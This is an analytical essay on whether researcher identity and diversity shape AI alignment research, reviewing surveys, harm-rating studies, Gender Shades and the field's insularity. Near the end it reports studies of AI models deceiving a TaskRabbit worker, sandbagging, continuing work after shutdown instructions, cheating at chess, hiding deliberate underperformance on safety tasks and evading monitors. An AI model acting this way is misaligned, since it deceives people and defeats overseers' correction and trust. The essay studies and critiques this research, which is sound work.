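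If these differences are real, recruiting more women could affect both what the field works on and whom it hires next. But the sample included only about 12 to 20 women. If there were 12, one woman changing her answer would shift the result for women by about eight percentage points. The survey was also exploratory and covered many questions, so a few gender differences could easily have appeared by chance.

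Many men in the survey held the same views. More than 55% of respondents, or about 70 people, agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary. Even if every woman agreed, men made up at least two-thirds of this group. A team that lacks this view could find plenty of men who hold it.

### Which values people put first

People who build AI differ from the public in their values, though not always in the direction critics of the field might expect. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared 140 AI practitioners with a census-matched sample of 516 Americans and 607 people who do small paid tasks online. Participants chose the five most important of 12 values. They then rated some of the values in particular settings, such as a bank's system for assessing loans, and chose between pairs of values that conflicted.

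In the census-matched sample, 76% of people put safety in their top five, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. But when practitioners rated values one at a time, they considered most of them less important than the public did.

The practitioners put fairness in their top five more often than the public did, although only 40% of them were women and 2.2% were Black, compared with 52% and 15% of the public sample. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that politics explains about 27% of the difference over fairness, as 52% of the practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public sample. Recruitment may also have contributed, since most practitioners answered an open call on Twitter that probably appealed to people interested in AI ethics. But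 if the result is right, a lab whose values matched the public's would put more emphasis on safety and less on fairness. People who want AI companies to care more about fairness can't assume that a more representative staff would care more about it.

Women and Black respondents rated most of the values as slightly more important than other respondents did. On a five-point scale, women rated fairness about 0.2 points higher, and Black respondents rated it about 0.3 points higher. The system's purpose made a larger difference. Respondents rated fairness about 0.7 points lower for a system that recommends films than for one that assesses loans.

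Jakesch and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from everything they knew, including the setting, demographics, politics and whether people had experienced discrimination. Together, these explained 7% to 15% of the variation in how important people considered each value. (0% would mean the information didn't help predict ratings, and 100% that it predicted them perfectly.) When two values conflicted, the figures were lower still, at 3% to 8%.

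### Philosophers' thought experiments

Some philosophers once suspected that men and women differ in their basic intuitions. In *Gender and Philosophical Intuition* (2014), Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich reported gender differences in responses to several well-known thought experiments. In one, a burglar steals a man's watch from his table and leaves an identical one in its place. The man, who hasn't noticed, believes there is a watch on the table. Women were more likely than men to say that he knows it.

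Buckwalter and Stich suggested that such differences might help explain why many women give up philosophy after their first courses. Most philosophy professors are men, and a student who keeps disagreeing with what her professor finds obvious might decide she has no talent for the subject. If they were right, philosophy would be a clear case of a field in which the majority mistook their own outlook for the truth.

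Other researchers mostly failed to reproduce the differences. Toni Adleberg, Morgan Thompson and Eddy Nahmias tested 14 scenarios and concluded in 2015 that gender differences in intuition were unlikely to play a significant role in driving women out of philosophy. Hamid Seyedsayamdost repeated several of the original comparisons and also found no reliable differences. Some of the original differences may have arisen by chance, because philosophers had found them by searching existing results for gender differences.

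Joshua Knobe reviewed the wider research in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019) and concluded that intuitions are remarkably stable across culture, gender and age. Stich and Edouard Machery replied that his review was misleading and that many studies do find differences, especially between cultures. The dispute over culture is still open, but the evidence that men and women have different philosophical intuitions is weak. If a lab uses thought experiments to decide what a chatbot should do, adding women to the discussion probably won't change many of the verdicts.

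### Judging harmful output

Few people have had their watch secretly replaced, so personal experience gives them little reason to disagree about such a case. Background should matter more when people judge whether a chatbot's remark is harmful, because some have been targets of similar remarks.

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked a varied group of Americans to rate 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Every rater judged every conversation, and 104 raters remained after the researchers excluded careless ones.

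In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably wider than usual. Across a larger set of conversations, they found that the combination of race and gender strongly affected ratings, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women.

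Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, ran a similar study of 1,000 AI-generated images with 637 raters, spread fairly evenly across 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. When raters judged how harmful they personally found an image, the probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater was 0.57. These probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53 when raters judged how harmful other people would find the image, perhaps because people can partly anticipate reactions they don't share.

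Rastogi and colleagues call demographics a "crucial proxy" for different viewpoints. That seems too strong for individuals, given how close these probabilities are to 0.5. But the differences were concentrated in certain images. In simulations with five-person panels, South Asian, Latino and Black panels each tended to flag 24 to 28 images that panels of everyone else would have passed, or about 5% to 6% of the 450 images in the bias category. The researchers had chosen images that trained reviewers disagreed about, so the rate for ordinary images would be lower. Even so, a company whose system produces millions of images could still miss many harmful ones.

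Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested in *Beyond Demographics* whether demographics can predict a particular person's ratings. They combined ratings from 2,614 people on five tasks, including the DICES conversations, and trained a language model to predict how each person would rate a text, sometimes including the person's age, gender, race and education in the input. For people who weren't in the training data, this information barely improved the predictions.

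For people who were in the training data, demographics helped the model predict ratings a little, but an ID number helped much more. Demographics helped mainly with raters who had a unique combination of traits, which the model could use like an ID number. The model was fairly small and had few raters to learn from on some tasks, so a larger study might still find a pattern. But if demographics and ratings were strongly linked, the model should have picked up some of that link.

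*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) also found weak effects. It asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 possible requests to an AI system. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. The content of the requests explained 27%. The trait figures understate how much traits contribute to disagreement, because some requests are plainly worse than others, and raters' traits can't explain that part of the variation.

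*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that people's demographics were generally only weakly associated with how they labelled social media posts about American elections. *Who and What?* (2026) found that hateful words affected older raters' judgements more than younger raters'. An average over all texts could hide such a difference, so demographics may matter more for some content than the overall figures suggest.

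### The ecological fallacy

These studies are consistent once we separate claims about groups from claims about individuals. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what individuals are like from figures about groups. In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson gave an example from the American census. States with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, but immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. This happened because immigrants tended to settle in states where other people were well educated.

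*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) applies this warning to people who rate text for toxicity. Adding the raters' social groups to a model did not significantly improve its predictions of individual ratings. A manager would commit the fallacy by concluding that a particular female applicant must be a sceptic because women in AI are less optimistic than men. More than a third of the women in the Pew survey were optimists.

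Groups can differ even when individuals are hard to predict. In the lynching example, a Black rater and a white rater picked at random would disagree about 56% of the time, compared with 46% for two white raters. Majority voting would turn this moderate difference between individuals into a large difference between panels. If a company used panels of five, a panel of white raters would pass the chatbot's reply about 75% of the time, and a panel of Black raters about 16% of the time.

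How useful identity is as a predictor therefore depends partly on how many people are involved. A company that recruits hundreds of raters, perhaps to train models on different groups' judgements, can expect group averages to hold roughly, but a team of six can't expect the one woman it hires to match the average for women. Táíwò's argument about elite capture suggests that she may also be less typical of women in general than a rater recruited online.

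### Politics, religion, class and experience of harm

Other traits, such as political views, predict people's values better than gender or race do, but only on some questions. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, liberals were 15.5% more likely than conservatives to put fairness ahead of performance, while neither gender nor race clearly predicted that choice.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, found that political affiliation was very useful for predicting answers to American opinion polls, but that demographic information of any kind added little on other tasks, such as judging hate speech. They also tested "value profiles", short descriptions of a person's values that a language model wrote after reading some of that person's earlier answers. These profiles predicted new answers better than demographics did in four of the five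 datasets where they could compare the two, but not in the opinion polls.

This supports the view that values matter more than identity, but the comparison favours the profiles because they come from the person's own answers to similar questions. AE Studio's survey is a fairer test because it used separate questionnaires for values and for opinions about alignment. Berg and colleagues could predict researchers' positions on alignment better than chance from their personality and moral outlook. The best single predictor of whether a researcher supported a pause in AI development was how much they valued liberty.

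The evidence on experience of harm is mixed. Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more abuse online rated requests as more harmful, and this was among the strongest predictors. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people who had experienced discrimination did not rate fairness as more important than others did, though they were more likely to put it ahead of privacy. An earlier study, cited by Homan and colleagues, found that people who often saw others suffer abuse online were less likely to call a post toxic, possibly because they had got used to it. Standpoint theorists don't think experience alone gives anyone a standpoint, so these findings don't contradict their view.

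Researchers have tested the effects of religion and class less. In Li and colleagues' study, income, race and the importance of religion in a person's life did not individually predict ratings. But income is a poor measure of class, and religion would probably matter more if researchers asked how a chatbot should discuss abortion or advise a son who wants to leave his widowed mother.

A company that knows which disagreement it needs to hear can often ask people about it directly. If it wants outside reviewers who disagree about abortion, their stated views will be a much better guide than their gender or religion. But it can't ask about a problem that nobody at the company has noticed. The surveys and rating studies share this limitation. They measured how people answer questions that researchers had already written, so they are weak evidence about whether a more varied group of researchers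 would have asked different questions.

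## Whether researchers' identity changes what gets studied

To find out whether different researchers would ask different questions, we would need to change who is in a field and see whether its topics change. Something close to this happened when American universities that had taught only men began to admit women.

### When men's universities admitted women

*Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research* (Truffa and Wong, 2024) studied 76 universities that began admitting women as undergraduates between 1960 and 1990, including Yale, Princeton and Johns Hopkins. It searched the titles and abstracts of about a million papers by researchers at these universities for gender-related words.

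Truffa and Wong compared universities that began admitting women at different times. Interest in gender was growing everywhere in those decades, so a before-and-after comparison alone would have mixed the effect of the new students with effects of the women's movement. Suppose one university admits women and goes on to publish ten more papers a year on gender, while a university that still admits only men publishes four more over the same period. The estimated effect is six papers a year.

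Three to six years after the change, women made up 28% of the graduating class on average, and the universities were publishing 44% more gender-related papers. Truffa and Wong estimate that every 79 additional women led to one additional paper a year.

The larger share of women on the faculty explains only 6% of the increase. Researchers who were already at the universities, nearly all of them men, published 57% more papers on gender than before. Truffa and Wong found several likely reasons. Universities added courses on gender, which may have given the people teaching them ideas for research. In psychology, which often uses students as experimental subjects, the increase was concentrated in experiments. Researchers also wrote more papers with female colleagues.

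This is strong evidence of cause and effect. Universities mainly admitted women because they were losing good applicants and money, not because their professors had become curious about gender, and research changed most where female enrolment rose most. The finding suggests that an AI lab could broaden its research partly by changing whom its existing staff meet. But gender is the topic women's arrival was most likely to affect, and it is harder to say which topics in alignment would change if more women, or more Nigerians, joined the field.

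### Who invents for women

For a 2021 article in *Science*, Rembrand Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson used software to classify 441,504 American medical patents from 1976 to 2010 by whether they focused on the health of women, men or neither (Koning, *Too few women get to invent*, The Conversation). Patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely than those from all-male teams to focus on women's health. For teams with a female majority, the figure was 18% (*While women inventors focus more on women's health*, AAAS).

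The researchers estimate that equal numbers of male and female inventors would have produced about 6,500 more inventions for women, an increase of 12%. These figures imply that roughly one patent in eight focused on women's health. A rate 35% higher is about one in six, so most of what women invented had no such focus. The difference is too small to predict what a particular inventor will work on, but across all inventors it could add up to thousands of inventions.

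Part of the difference arises because more women work in fields such as gynaecology. But IESE Business School's *Patently underrepresented* (2021) reports that the difference also appears within narrow areas of medicine, where women were more likely to spot a use for women's health. Choice of field is therefore less likely to explain the whole difference, though inventors were not randomly assigned to teams.

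Koning, Samila and Ferguson found in an earlier paper, *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (2020), that areas with more female inventors patented more inventions for women only if women led the teams. More women in supporting roles made no difference.

That is hard to reconcile with Truffa and Wong's results, since undergraduates are among the least powerful people at a university. Perhaps professors can follow up whatever interests them, while a junior inventor's idea is pursued only if the team's leader backs it. AI companies probably resemble the inventors' workplaces more than they resemble universities in the 1970s. If so, the small share of women in senior AI jobs may affect the choice of topics more than the share among new staff does.

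### New ideas that others don't use

In *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) looked for differences across every academic subject. They used software to extract the main concepts from about 1.2 million American doctoral theses from 1977 to 2015, then counted the pairs of concepts in each that no earlier thesis had connected. For example, Lilian Bruch's thesis was the first to link "HIV" with "monkeys", which was important because scientists often trace the virus to nonhuman primates. The typical thesis introduced four new links, and a fifth of theses introduced none.

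Students introduced more new links between concepts if few people in their subject shared their gender or race. Women introduced more than men, and non-white students more than white students. But later theses were less likely to take up links introduced by women and non-white students. Hofstra and colleagues compared students in the same subject, university and year, so the results don't simply reflect women choosing more inventive subjects.

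The National Association of Scholars' *Diverse Identities Are Irrelevant to Science* suggests that the study may show the opposite of its stated conclusion. The objection has some merit, because a new combination of ideas isn't necessarily a good one. About half of all new links never appeared in another thesis, and some of them surely weren't worth reusing.

The study also found that women tended to connect concepts from more distant subjects, and that other researchers rarely take up such links, whoever introduces them. This explains part of the gap in uptake without prejudice, though a distant link may be ignored because few people know both subjects well enough to use it, rather than because it is a poor idea. Even when others took up their ideas, people whose gender was in the minority gained less from it. The gap in their chances of becoming research faculty was about 4% when uptake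 was at the median, and 15% when it was much higher. If their ideas were worse, that gap shouldn't widen as the ideas prove more useful.

An AI lab may therefore achieve little by hiring people with unusual ideas if nobody else works on those ideas. The study covers doctoral students, who can put almost anything they like into a thesis, but lab employees usually need their colleagues' support much sooner, to get computing time for an experiment.

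### Topics in AI research

The evidence on AI is weaker because it only compares what different people already work on. In 2019, *How gender diverse is the workforce of AI research?*, from the British innovation foundation Nesta, compared AI papers with and without a female co-author. Those with a female co-author were more applied and more concerned with society, and used words such as "fairness", "mental" and "health" more prominently. But the comparison covered only British papers on machine learning and society from 2012 and 2015, so all of them were already about society to some degree. AI research has also changed greatly since then.

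In *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*, Tao and Varshney (2021) examined 71,605 machine learning papers from a public archive and identified the 1,077 whose authors had filed them under "computers and society". They used software to estimate the gender and race of the 103,094 authors from their names.

By these estimates, women were about 21% of the people who had never written a paper on society and 27% of those who had written only about society. Black and Hispanic researchers also made up a slightly larger share of the second group than of the first, while Asian researchers made up a much smaller share. Together, these figures imply that roughly 4.2% of the women and 3.3% of the men had written at least one paper on society. Women were therefore about a quarter more likely to work on the subject, but few did, and men still wrote most of the research on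 it.

Names are a poor guide to race, and the software often confuses Hispanic people with southern Europeans. We also can't tell from the comparison why the groups differ. Women may choose social topics because of what they have experienced, in which case recruiting more women into technical alignment might change its topics. Or they may find it easier to get jobs in those areas than in ones where men already hold the senior posts, in which case women who got the same jobs as men might do much the same research.

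### The Gender Shades audit

The best-known case of a researcher's experience leading to a discovery about AI is that of computer scientist Joy Buolamwini. She told Congress in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019) that face analysis software had failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She then tested commercial systems for similar failures and published the results with Timnit Gebru.

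*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined two photo collections that researchers used to test facial analysis software. About 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin. A system could therefore score well on these tests and still fail on most people with darker skin.

They built a more balanced test from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations differed greatly in skin colour. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale. In spring 2017 they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female.

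Overall, the products were right between 88% and 94% of the time. The error rates for each group, in per cent, were very different:

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Looking at skin colour or gender alone would have hidden the highest error rates. Face++ made hardly any errors on darker-skinned men but got about a third of darker-skinned women wrong.

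The African photographs were generally of lower quality, which might have explained the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had good photographs and members with a wide range of skin colours. The pattern was the same, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

The companies received the results in December 2017, before the press did. By August 2018 all three had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best and worst groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++. IBM was the first to release an update, but its gap was still almost 17 points. That same August, Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

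### A particular person or a particular test

The field may have needed Buolamwini, because most of the thousands of engineers who had worked on face analysis could sit in front of a camera without noticing anything wrong. Or it may have needed a test broken down by skin colour and gender, which anyone could have designed.

The companies' response favours the second reading. Their staff can't have changed much in eight months, yet they fixed most of the problem once they and the public knew about it. Amazon's results suggest that a company needs to be tested itself, since publicity about its rivals had not been enough.

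Other researchers had found parts of the problem earlier. A 2012 study showed that face recognition worked less well on women, Black people and the young, and American government tests in 2015 found more errors on women's faces. The government's researchers also tested for ethnicity, but they used country of origin as a stand-in, and none of their ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. This left out the people on whom the software was likely to do worst.

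People can also discover failures they could never experience. Buolamwini's testimony describes a study in which 24 leading pedestrian detection systems missed children more often than adults. The researchers were all adults, but their study came after *Gender Shades*, which may have taught researchers to look for such gaps.

Buolamwini lists a lack of diversity as only one source of bias, alongside misleading tests and poor data. She also describes a harm that her audit would not have measured. Uber used face recognition to check its drivers' identity, and one transgender driver reported more than 100 checks in 18 months. An accuracy test counts a driver who eventually passes each check as a success, even though the driver has lost time and fares by pulling over to take the photograph.

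Once someone has discovered a kind of failure, a company can add it to its standard tests and no longer depends on having someone who would notice it from experience. Personal experience is therefore most useful for finding failures that aren't yet on anyone's list. But experience wasn't enough on its own. Many people must have had trouble with facial analysis software before Joy Buolamwini did, but few of them were studying at MIT and able to run an audit. Her case is famous because it succeeded, so it doesn't show how often a researcher's background leads to a discovery.

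### Race in safety papers

The AI safety community may leave some harms unstudied because few of its members have experienced them. Silva and Oduro argue that the field treats the well-being of prosperous white people as that of humanity. They analysed 69,290 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They used language models to sort the papers by title and abstract into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else.

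The share of papers on safety grew from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook the share on ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and six of those mentioned it only as a feature of a dataset. About 11% of safety papers mentioned harms from AI to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

Part of this contrast comes from the method. Silva and Oduro told the models to label work on social bias as ethics unless a paper studied it mainly as a safety problem of advanced AI. A paper on racist chatbots would usually count as ethics, whatever its writers called it. Silva and Oduro admit that their finding that research on race falls under ethics is "partly true by construction". The small number of safety papers that mention race also depends on these labels, because most papers about race had already been labeled ethics, though they offer it as an independent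 check.

The figures on harm have a similar problem. The models did not count catastrophic risk alone as a harm to people, so they might have classified an abstract about stopping AI from helping terrorists start a pandemic as mentioning no harm to anyone. The 11% therefore does not measure how much safety researchers care about people.

Their other checks are more convincing. The models separately recorded whether each abstract described racial harm in the language of safety or ethics, and only three of the 254 papers focused on race used the language of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of all papers. The models also placed 91 papers in a category of safety research that explicitly includes tests for biased output, and race was not an important topic in any of them.

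Yet safety papers don't concentrate on extinction either. Only 28, or 1.3%, were mainly about deceptive scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological weapons or keeping control of AI systems. Nearly three-quarters were about how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave. A paper on how a network works internally may have no reason to mention racism or pandemics.

### Dividing the work between two fields

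Safety researchers can reply that leaving a subject to another field isn't the same as neglecting it. The conferences published 1,213 papers on ethics and 1,282 on safety in 2025, and ethics kept roughly the same share of papers throughout the period. On these figures, the growth of safety research did not displace ethics research.

This is a good reply to the claim that every safety paper should discuss race, but it works less well when a safety method itself causes the harm. Silva and Oduro cite research showing that efforts to make models less toxic can harm speakers of African American English. If a filter misclassifies the dialect as abuse, a model trained with that filter may learn to avoid the dialect. Safety researchers should address the harms their own methods cause rather than leave them to another field. But the researchers who found such problems published them as ethics, so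 the people who build the filters may never read about them.

The division also works only if the other field does its share. About 6% of the ethics papers focused on race, and fewer than 2% named Black communities, although the count missed some papers that referred to them only implicitly. A count of papers can't show whether that is too little, because that depends on how serious the harms are compared with everything else the field studies.

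Even if the safety field neglects race, these counts don't show that the field's makeup is the cause. Silva and Oduro did not record who wrote the papers. Funders' priorities, or the ease of publishing results from automated tests, could produce the same pattern whatever the field's makeup.

### Linking authors to topics

To find the cause, analysts would need to link alignment researchers' topics to their backgrounds and views. Researchers could report their own gender, race, nationality and class background, so that analysts wouldn't have to guess from names. AE Studio's survey already asked alignment researchers about their moral and political views. If respondents to a new survey agreed to have their answers linked to their papers, analysts could test whether worldview predicts a person's topics better than gender does.

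The analysts should decide in advance which topics they expect to vary with researchers' identity. They might count papers that test models in languages other than English, examine harm to people who never use the system, or ask whether a model treats religious users fairly. They should classify each paper under several definitions of safety. They should also compare researchers with similar training, employers and funding, because otherwise they might mistake the effect of a grant for the effect of a researcher's upbringing.

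That would still leave open whether people's backgrounds change their topics or people choose jobs that suit interests they already have. Truffa and Wong's method could help. MATS, the AI safety fellowship, places newcomers with established researchers, so analysts could track what these mentors study before and after they first supervise someone from an unfamiliar background, and compare them with mentors who haven't yet done so. Past American visa lotteries offer another test, because they randomly determined which companies could employ the foreign researchers they had chosen. If the winners' teams later studied different problems from the losers' teams, the foreign researchers would be a likely reason.

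## How insular alignment research is, and what that has cost

A research community can be closed and still be right. Astronomers, for example, talk mostly to other astronomers and still predict eclipses well. Critics of alignment research therefore have to show both that its members hear too little from outsiders and that this has led them into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. There is much better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

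### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers, published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, for 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety and "algorithmic bias" for ethics. A language model then discarded papers that weren't mainly about either field, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by its mix of safety and ethics keywords, scored each author by that author's papers, and built a network linking authors who had written a paper together.

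Roytburg and Miller's main measure was homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. They calculated it as the share of co-authorship ties that join two people from the same field, which was 83.1%. To see what chance would produce, they kept the ties fixed, randomly reassigned the safety and ethics labels, and recalculated the share 1,000 times. If authors were evenly split between the fields, random labels would put about half of the ties within a field. The real share was significantly higher than the shares with random labels.

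Some of that difference was bound to appear, because an author's label depends on the same papers that create the ties. If two people write only two papers, both together and both about tricking chatbots into breaking their rules, they both count as safety researchers and their tie counts as one within safety. A researcher whose papers contain only safety keywords can never have a tie to one whose papers contain only ethics keywords, since their joint paper would count towards both scores. Shuffling the labels removes this built-in similarity between co-authors, so the comparison exaggerates how much researchers prefer to work within their own field. A fairer test would label the authors in each pair using only papers they didn't write together.

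The two fields also overlap more than you would expect from the headline figure. The author network included only people with at least two papers, and 51% of them had used keywords from both fields. Many of them may not be experts in both, since a single keyword from the second field was enough to be counted.

Roytburg and Miller also found that most of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers run through a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% on 88.1%. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figures were still 52.9% and 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the structure of the network, in which a few prolific people would link any two groups.

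A chain of up to five ties connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, modestly below the 21.5% when the labels were random. Pairs of ethics researchers were connected this way even less often (15.0%).

The study is good evidence that safety and ethics researchers write papers together less often than they could, though its 83.1% figure probably overstates the division. It is poor evidence of how insular alignment research is, because it leaves out preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much of that research first appears.

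### Forums, funders and friends

In a 2024 study, Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors examined four ways the alignment community develops and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI, joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and discovers the forums. The student takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading safety papers that other members posted. By then, the same community has shaped the student's reading, career and idea of what the main risks are.

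According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, Ahmed told a Stanford workshop that this shared ideology had made the community very good at building a field and passing on information. At the same event, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that the field's own theory is a reason to involve more people. Alignment researchers worry that a system told to maximise an incomplete measure of what people want will sacrifice whatever the measure leaves out. If they are right, it matters a great deal who helps write the measure.

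*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes the money and friendships behind the field. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is one of the funders the article describes. That could have made the article less critical of funders, though it is fairly critical of the community as a whole.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has close ties to effective altruism. It gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and the publication of Transformer's article. A small circle of similar donors pays for much of the training of new researchers, including at MATS. Many researchers and funders live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. METR, which tests AI companies' models, has hired people from those companies and from the field's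 funders. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled the resulting conflicts of interest in good faith.

Much of the research also skips peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Many researchers instead post on LessWrong or the more selective Alignment Forum, where even professional alignment researchers must earn the trust of existing members before they can join. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

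Peer review might not help as much as its defenders hope. Some overworked machine learning reviewers now use ChatGPT to do their reviews. The forums often provide quicker and more detailed criticism, though it comes mostly from people who already read them.

Companies add a separate kind of secrecy. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers mainly for how they would make the company look. Researchers then avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. Hiring people with more varied perspectives would do little to change this.

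People in the field make many of the same complaints. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Eight said the field was too insular, and four said its members didn't think enough for themselves. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for forecasting AI progress, criticised groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, for keeping results secret. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that some of the insularity was deliberate, because people wanted to work only with others who shared their views.

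The interviewer chose people partly to get a range of opinions, and nobody from MIRI took part, so we can't infer that half the field agrees. Still, the community seems to meet several of Janis's conditions for groupthink, including isolation and similar backgrounds, though it doesn't seem to have silenced its critics. It is also gaining newcomers quickly. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. These recruits may bring new ideas or mostly learn the existing ones.

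### Scheming models and signing apes

The most detailed accusation of bad research concerns work on "scheming", in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals that people didn't intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The paper came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

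In the best-known of the ape projects, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee named Washoe much like a child and taught her 132 signs. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and enthusiasts concluded that she could combine words to make new ones. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee called Nim. But when he recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs, he found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and just repeated a request for an orange. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

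Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming risks the same confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. Most safety researchers sincerely fear powerful AI, so they may read ambiguous behaviour as sinister. A small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers, and they all come from a close community that expects AGI soon. If one of them overinterprets a result, the others may be inclined to do the same.

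In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test designed to keep out bots. People who retell it often omit that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. In another study, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did. The researchers presented this as evidence that models might hide their abilities, but it could just show that models follow instructions.

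Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a menacing story can make ordinary behaviour look alarming. For example, a model told both to finish a set of problems at all costs and to shut itself down might sometimes keep working. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, might be just as inconsistent, and nobody would be alarmed. They suggest that researchers use control conditions, report how often a behaviour occurs, and stop attributing human intentions to models without supporting evidence.

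They want better evidence because they take the risk seriously. They accept, for example, that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat at chess in 74% of games by rewriting the position on the board.

The faults they describe are real, but it is less clear that insularity caused them. The ape researchers included established academics, and their errors persisted for years. Terrace, who was one of these researchers and had wanted the opposite result, exposed the problem by using a better method.

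Later evaluations have met some of the criticism. In 2026 OpenAI compared one model's performance on matched coding tasks, the kind of control Summerfield and colleagues asked for. The model did worse when the work was framed as safety research, and its responses didn't disclose this. The UK AI Security Institute has found that newer models are better at getting past monitors in tests. The worry about covert misbehaviour has held up better than some of the early evidence for it, though these results don't establish that any model has a secret long-term plan.

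### The rush into interpretability

Another criticism is that too many researchers crowded into the same approach. In AE Studio's 2024 survey, Berg and colleagues found that alignment researchers were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a neural network produces its answers by examining its internal parts, and evaluations, which test how models behave. Berg and colleagues suspected that both were popular because they offered quick, measurable and prestigious progress.

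Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics who study language processing complained instead that newcomers ignored mainstream conferences and so kept rediscovering existing methods. Interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in 2024 that students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund.

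Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of this work. Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety tools that could be useful within 18 months.

The clearest harm from insularity here is the effort spent rediscovering methods, which reading other people's papers would have saved. It is harder to call the choice of interpretability a mistake, because nobody could have known how far it would get without trying, and some of the resulting tools are useful. The labs also changed course themselves after seeing the results. The more plausible criticism is that funders and training programmes sent too many people into interpretability after the labs, leaving fewer to test the alternatives. Academic fields have fashions too, so a more open community might have done much the same.

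### Misjudging one's colleagues

Alignment researchers surveyed by AE Studio generally thought that existing research agendas covered the range of plausible approaches poorly and weren't on track to solve alignment. AE Studio has an interest in this result, because it pursues neglected approaches itself. We also can't tell from the answers which approaches were missing.

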